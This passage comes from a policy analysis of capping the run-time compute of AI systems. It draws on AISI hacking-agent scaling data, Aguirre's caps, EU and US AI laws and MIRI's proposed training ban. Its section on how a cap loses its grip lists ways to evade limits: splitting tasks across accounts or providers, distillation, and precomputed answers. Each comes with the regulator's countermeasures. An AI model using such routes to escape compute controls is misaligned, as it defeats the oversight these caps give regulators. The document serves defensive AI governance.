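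Some systems have no room for a cap above base compute. Pimpale and colleagues found that the best public scaffold scored 29 points higher than a simple one around the same network. With a margin that large, the highest permitted score in the invented case would be 31, and the system already scores 40. The regulator would have to set the cap below base compute, improve the test scaffold until a smaller margin was reasonable, or not allow the system.

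### Curves from real agents

Tests of hacking agents provide the best current data. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The calculation also assumes a constant gain per doubling, since 8 points per tenfold increase equals about 2.4 points per doubling. AISI cautioned that its samples were too small to measure the success rates precisely.

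AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no special skill for this.

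A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, METR's measure of task length, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the best models on short hacking tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million.

These two points are enough to estimate a rough cap. A twentyfold increase in tokens multiplied the horizon by seven, so the horizon grows roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.65. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the horizon below 8 hours. Getting from 2 hours to 8 takes about 8.5 times as many tokens, or 21 million per task. If the regulator aims for 4 hours instead, to leave a margin for better scaffolds, the cap falls to about 7 million.

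The cap would have to be different for each network. AISI reports that another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of budgets. By the same calculation, that model could use about 160 million tokens before it reached 8 hours, though this is well beyond the range AISI reports. Newer models generally gain more from a larger budget, so a cap based on last year's curve would be too loose for this year's network.

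The slope also varies with the task, even within a family of models. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench.

Testers can measure a full curve without a separate run for every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends taking one completed run and applying lower budgets to it afterwards. If an agent solved a task after using 3 million tokens, it counts as a success at 5 million and a failure at 1 million. This saves money and reduces the effect of luck on the comparison, although an agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently.

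The study applied this kind of analysis to agents that attack systems and agents that defend them. A larger budget raised success on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, but made no meaningful difference on BOTS v1, a defensive one. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a run-time cap could restrict attackers without hindering defenders much, but a single defensive benchmark is weak evidence for it.

### When the curve bends

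In early 2025, Ord wrote that a network trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it had 10,000 times the run-time compute. The 0.7 rule gives a similar figure, 10^26.8. Ord cited OpenAI's o3 as evidence that systems could use such large multiples, since it had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But many techniques reached a plateau that more compute couldn't overcome, and Ord doubted that a GPT-4-level network could make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

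The October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is more favourable to training limits. It treats a tenfold increase in run-time compute as equivalent to 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, though the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Ord concludes that regulators can keep training thresholds, because the most capable systems will probably still be those with a great deal of training compute. Ord also recommends that regulators test models with large run-time budgets.

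Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from extra tokens in models from every half-year studied, on benchmarks that mostly consist of questions with fixed answers, although newer models can generally use more tokens before they reach their best score. AISI's hacking agents, by contrast, were still improving at 100 million tokens, so a regulator can't count on them to level off on their own. The likely explanation is feedback, since AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so a token cap on medical advice would have little effect unless it was very low.

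A score that rises by the same amount with each doubling of the token budget can look as if it has levelled off, because the second half of any budget is just one doubling. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent had to improve another model's scores by training it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. If the score had risen steadily through ten doublings, the last one would also have contributed 10% of the improvement. The study's better evidence for a ceiling is that extra compute soon stopped helping on harder problems.

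The opposite mistake, underestimating how much scores will rise, is more dangerous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models benchmark scores as an S-shaped function of capability that is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. If scores also follow this curve as run-time compute grows, a slope measured at the bottom will be far too shallow to predict the steep part.

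Suppose a system completes 5% of dangerous tasks and gains 2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the regulator will accept 15%. If the trend is a straight line, the system reaches 15% after five tenfold increases, or at 100,000 times base compute. If it is an S-curve with the same starting slope, the system reaches 15% at only about 750 times. Dangerous abilities often start from a low score like this one, so testers should run the system at budgets above the proposed cap to confirm that it stays under the limit up to the cap.

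### Skills that arrive in jumps

On some tasks, the success rate stays at zero until the token budget is large. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 20 million would have recorded a success rate and a slope of zero, and the formula gives no cap when the slope is zero. Counting completed steps instead of completed attacks can show progress earlier, as long as the steps are similar in difficulty.

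Tools can cause jumps in capability that don't depend on compute. When an agent gets a password, a private database or a chess engine, its score can rise with the same number of tokens. In an extreme case, the thousand-line program answered nearly every question for GPT-5.4-mini, so a larger token budget would have changed almost nothing. Converting these gains into training compute doesn't help much, since a tool like Toolformer's calculator can have a large compute-equivalent gain while adding no compute at run time.

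Testers therefore need a separate curve for each set of tools that the rule permits, and they have to base the cap on the most capable set. If an operator adds a tool that wasn't in the test, the old cap is no longer valid.

### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human is unusual in proposing specific numbers for the whole aggregate. It would initially limit all the computation behind any output, including training, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate of computation a system uses to produce outputs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would have to report systems above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The caps are meant as a backstop against superintelligence, and regulators could adjust them.

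Dividing the rate cap by the compute needed to write at human speed gives the number of human-speed streams the cap allows. Keep the Future Human's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made* puts the original GPT-4 at 560 trillion operations per token and human thought at about 7 tokens a second. One stream then needs 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cap allows about 25,000 of them.

560 trillion is almost certainly too high. At two operations per weight, it would mean GPT-4 used 280 trillion weights for each token, but the same chapter says the largest models have trillions of weights in total. Roberts and colleagues put one pass through a 70-billion-weight network at 140 billion operations. The leaked number Aguirre used should probably have been 560 billion, which would correspond to 280 billion weights. In that case, the cap allows about 25 million streams.

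| Network and source of the figure | FLOP/s for one human-speed stream | Streams under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, at 560 trillion operations per token | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 25,500 |
| Llama 405B, Aguirre's figure from an Nvidia brochure | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 330,000 |
| Llama 405B, at two operations per weight | 5.7 × 10¹² | 18 million |
| GPT-4, at 560 billion operations per token | 3.9 × 10¹² | 25.5 million |
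| A network that uses 10 billion weights per token | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 710 million |

The two figures for Llama differ by a factor of about 50, perhaps partly because people count operations differently. Keep the Future Human approximates a system's rate by the total speed of the computers running it, but chips that generate text often do far less arithmetic than they could. A law would have to state whether it counts the operations a network performs or those its chips could perform.

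Even 25,000 streams in one aggregate are equivalent to a large company in which everyone works without a break and can read everyone else's notes. With 25 million streams, the aggregate is comparable to the workforce of a large country. Because the cap applies to connected work, a company could still serve many separate customers, but the cap would hardly restrict any single agent. On a network with GPT-4's corrected number of operations per token, the 50 million tokens that gave AISI's best models a 14-hour horizon would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the cap allows in less than a third of a second.

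Aguirre's own estimate for o3 makes the cap look much tighter. The chapter puts o3's use at 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP for each question of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match one person's speed, o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is the entire permitted rate. This figure may also be too high if it assumes the same compute per token. In any case, a rate cap would only slow o3 down. At a tenth of the permitted rate, it could finish a 10²²-FLOP puzzle in about a quarter of an hour.

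The total cap also does little to limit run-time compute. A system running at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁷ operations. The 21 million tokens calculated earlier for an 8-hour hacking horizon use only about 10¹⁹ FLOP at the corrected GPT-4 rate, a hundred-millionth of the total cap. A limit on what one agent can do in a single task must therefore count run-time compute separately from training compute.

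Both caps become looser as networks improve. If a new network does the same work with half the operations per token, the rate cap allows twice as many streams. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of AI benchmarks has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year. Much of that comes from cheaper hardware and lower prices, which don't affect a cap in FLOP. For training, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that pace, a network trained with 10²⁷ FLOP two years from now would match one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today.

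A rate cap for a single aggregate would have to be far lower than Aguirre's figure. If a regulator limited one system to the equivalent of 100 human-speed streams of GPT-4, the cap would be 100 × 7 × 560 billion, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is roughly 250,000 times lower than Aguirre's figure and less than the rated speed of one high-end AI chip, so the regulator couldn't enforce it by monitoring only large clusters of chips.

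## What current laws count and how a cap is checked

A limit on a whole AI system would be new in law. The main laws on advanced AI allow any amount of computation. They use the total amount of training computation to decide which developers have extra duties, such as assessing dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents.

| Law | Training threshold | What counts towards it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
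| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | All training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Training; unclear for fine-tuning | Revoked |

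Under Article 51, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but its developer can contest this. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists the kinds of training that count. The two state laws set a fixed threshold rather than a presumption. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are almost identical, so a developer can do one calculation for both. The executive order only required reports to the government, and Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above its threshold at the end of 2024.

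*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, US federal and British rules in September 2026 and found that all attach duties to training compute and none to run-time compute. It leaves out SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose definitions don't count run-time compute either. A network below the training-compute threshold can therefore run for a month in the best scaffold available without triggering these duties.

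The state laws do cover some aspects of use. For example, large developers in California must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But this duty applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model above the threshold.

### Where scaffolds and tools already count

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to covering the whole aggregate. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to test these models in ways that are unlikely to underestimate their capabilities, for example by varying the run-time compute, scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, they must draw out as much capability as people who might misuse the model could, and match the scaffolds and tools they expect in ordinary use. If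 they know how others use similar models, they must also consider those set-ups.

The code requires only its signatories to test with scaffolds and tools, and only for models in the law's highest-risk class. It sets no limit on what an operator may add later. If a company finds an unacceptable risk, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A run-time cap could be one of those safeguards, but the company would have to propose it.

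The European Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the highest-risk class. The criteria in its *Recital 111* include the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, and the Commission states in an FAQ that these factors can be decisive for models used in agents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed that year, treated added software more directly. It would have regulated a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative, and it classed giving a model tools or data as a "post-training modification". Before training began, the developer would have needed a written plan for assessing the risks of such modifications.

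But the bill covered a scaffold only if it covered the network inside, which generally meant a network that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A 10²⁵-operation network in an excellent scaffold would not have been covered. The bill also excluded harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause that harm. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have similar exclusions. Courts would find this test hard to apply, since much of a system's ability can depend on the network and the scaffold working together.

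SB 1047 also set a threshold in operations per second, defining a computing cluster as a set of connected machines that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. This is the same number as Aguirre's rate cap, but the bill used it only to determine which operators had to check on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The definition is still a useful precedent because it is based on the chips' capacity rather than their actual use.

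### A proposed ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The prohibition threshold is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. It's also below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), which MIRI doesn't consider dangerous in the relevant sense.

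MIRI would prefer to limit capability itself, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Training compute can be limited in advance. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, so MIRI deliberately chose a low limit. It also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

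The agreement would monitor clusters of at least 16 H100s, a common AI chip. MIRI calculates that 16 of them would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to its rated maximum, so a real run would take longer. However, MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor clusters this small reliably. One commenter thinks superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, nobody could enforce a training threshold. The proposal therefore depends on the true figure being much higher.

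MIRI's explanation of its thresholds doesn't include a number for run-time compute. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, a network trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 630 times its normal run-time compute to match one trained with 10²⁶, assuming the gains continued that far. A run-time cap is therefore useful even alongside a very low training limit.

### Who can count what

A developer trains a network once and keeps the records, but thousands of companies and individuals may run it. Each of them sees only part of what an aggregate does.

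| Who | What they can count | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's host | Tokens, calls and copies running at once | Work at other hosts; which calls belong to the same task |
| The data centre | Chips and operations per second | What the operations are for |
| The scaffold's developer | Code, prompts and permitted tools | What customers add |
| Nobody, if weights are public and people run them privately | Nothing | Everything |

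Ansari graded twenty ways to monitor, verify or limit run-time use by how close they are to practical use. The evidence came from four large providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen mechanisms already have a commercial basis, two could be ready in two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. These are the most relevant to a cap:

| Mechanism | Cap it would help to check | Ansari's grade |
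|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request, including reasoning and stored text | Operations or steps | Available now |
| Identifying accounts and tracing their requests | Copies and attempts | Available now |
| Rate limits for each customer | Operations per second | Available now |
| Tool permissions and sandboxes | Tool lists | Available now |
| Cryptographic signatures on tool requests | Tool lists | Available now, at two of the four providers |
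| Secure hardware that attests which model ran | Any cap specific to one network | Two to three years |
| Mathematical proof that a given network produced an output | Any cap specific to one network | Five to ten years |
| Measuring the electricity each request uses | Operations, as an independent check | Speculative |

"Available now" means a company already sells the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, the signatures on tool requests let a provider confirm that its own model wrote a request, but outsiders can't check them. Ansari assigned the grades alone. A second rater checked seven, agreed with five, and graded the other two one step more cautiously.

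Today's commercial rate limits do not cap the total number of tokens used on a task. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute in May 2026, and its highest allowed up to 10 million. The earlier calculation for hacking agents gave a cap of 21 million tokens per task. If all of these were input tokens, a customer on the lowest tier would reach the cap after almost 12 hours and one on the highest after about two minutes. Both could then continue, because the limits exist to share out capacity and prevent abuse.

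None of the twenty mechanisms counts the dependent steps in a task. The scaffold usually runs on the customer's machine, so the host receives a series of calls without necessarily knowing which ones belong together. Stored text could help the host link them, because many agents resend the whole conversation with each call and the host records how much of it matches text it has already processed. But OpenAI's ordinary store keeps text for an hour at most, and a scaffold that rewrites its notes between calls would produce few matches. A cap on steps per task therefore needs a task identifier from the operator, with audits to discourage false ones.

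The grades also depend on the host being honest. Ansari rated each mechanism against developers, hosts, users and people who modify a model, at three levels of skill and resources. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 were adequate against an unskilled user, six against a moderately capable user and three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself, and 17 were completely inadequate.

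When people run public weights on their own machines, no host keeps records. Ansari would fall back on controls in the chips. Such controls could help with large clusters, but a cap of 100 human-speed streams of GPT-4 is below the rated speed of a single high-end chip, so regulators would have to monitor very small installations. For public weights, the practical time to apply a limit is before release. Testers can run the network with the largest run-time budget a likely misuser could afford, and the developer can withhold the weights if the result exceeds the limit.

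### How a cap loses its grip

The easiest way around a cap is to divide the work between accounts. Suppose an agent reaches its cap of 21 million tokens, saves its notes and continues from another account. AISI's figures imply that with 42 million tokens it would have a time horizon of about 12.5 hours instead of 8. Typically, one account stops just below the cap and another, with the same payment details or tools, continues from similar notes. The accounting rule should add up all the work a person or organisation does on a task, across all accounts. SB 53 already combines a company's revenue with that of its affiliates, and Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer.

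Work divided between providers is harder to detect, because each sees only its own share. The providers would have to report to a common body, which raises a privacy problem. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveilling communications. Providers could reduce the intrusion by reporting only the total usage of their largest customers, without any text, though this would miss someone who divided a task among enough providers to avoid being one of the largest customers at any of them.

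A developer can also train a scaffold's skill into the weights, which Gai and colleagues did with varying success in their experiments. The system then needs fewer calls and less code at run time for the same score. Testers would notice a jump in what the network can do without its scaffold. The rule is to add the extra training, and the computation that produced its examples, to the training total, and then to measure the retrained network as a new one.

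Current laws count only some of the changes made to a model after its original training. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count later training by the developer. In Europe, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone else who modifies a model becomes its provider, with the responsibilities that brings, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the United States start counting fine-tuning at 15% of the original compute, because they found a measurable improvement at 14.4%.

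Distillation is a bigger gap. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from those above its threshold (A&O Shearman, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*), but the replacement has no such clause. The Commission's guidelines don't count the larger model's training, yet Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets them as considering the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled variant is a general-purpose model. A cap should state in its own text how it treats distilled models.

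Computation done in advance leaves even less to count at run time. A stronger model may already have written the scaffold or worked out thousands of answers for the agent to look up. The sign of this is a high score that takes very little computation and barely changes when testers substitute a smaller network. Testers can also try new tasks that need the same skills but nobody could have prepared for. If the score falls sharply, the skill was probably in the stored material.

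A cap should count stored work as the amount of computation originally used to produce it. Casper and colleagues already include the creation of scaffolding in a system's development, and want developers to list each activity, with its computation and any estimates, in a report that auditors can check. Hosts need a similar rule for text they store between calls, because their meters record it separately from newly processed text and a cap on new computation alone would not count it.

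Finally, a cap weakens even without evasion, because improved networks and scaffolds produce more capability from the same number of operations. The sign is a rising score on a fixed set of tests, run each time at exactly the permitted amount of computation. The accounting rule is to weight operations, so if a new system reaches the old score with half the computation, each of its operations should count as two. Regulators would have to re-measure systems regularly, because nobody can calculate the weight from a log of operations.

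### Keeping the cap up to date

Suppose a regulator sets a cap at a quarter of the computation that its tests suggest would be dangerous. If systems become three times as efficient each year, this margin lasts about 15 months. If they become six times as efficient each year, which is the more recent estimate for training, it lasts about nine months. Run-time efficiency may improve at a different pace, but these figures indicate roughly how often someone has to check the cap.

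Existing review schedules are mostly slower. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. New York's first yearly report, with any recommended updates, is due in 2028. The European Commission plans to review the code of practice at least every two years, though it can change the 10²⁵ threshold separately. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its threshold each year by regulation, without a new law. Casper and colleagues recommend reviews every three or six months.

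These reviews may also move the threshold in the wrong direction for a cap. California aims to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on the most advanced models, so its threshold will probably have to rise as training runs grow. The experts who led the drafting of the European code expected the code to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might soon cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the threshold would make sense for finding the leading developers. But a cap meant to keep capability below a fixed level normally has to fall, because each operation achieves more over time, so a single number in law cannot serve both purposes well.

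A workable schedule would combine a short test every three months with a full measurement once a year. Operators should also repeat the short test whenever they change the network or add a tool. Independent evaluators should carry out the full measurement, since developers benefit from a loose cap. The evaluators need the operator's scaffolds, enough computation to go beyond the cap, and time to write better scaffolds of their own. The code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

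The regulator should tighten the cap if any of these happens:

- The best system scores above the tolerated level, minus the margin, while staying within the cap.
- A new scaffold or tool uses up a large part of the margin.
- The score rises faster with extra computation than it did in the last full measurement.
- Audits find work split between accounts, or an incident reveals an ability that the tests missed.

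A regulator could relax the cap if evaluators worked hard on new scaffolds over several rounds and the score stayed well below the limit. It could also relax the cap if an earlier high score turned out to come from cheating or leaked answers, or if better safeguards made the same capability less dangerous. Relaxing the cap should take more evidence than tightening it, because failing to find a better scaffold is weak evidence that none exists, and because nobody can recall weights released under a looser cap if a later test puts the score above the limit.
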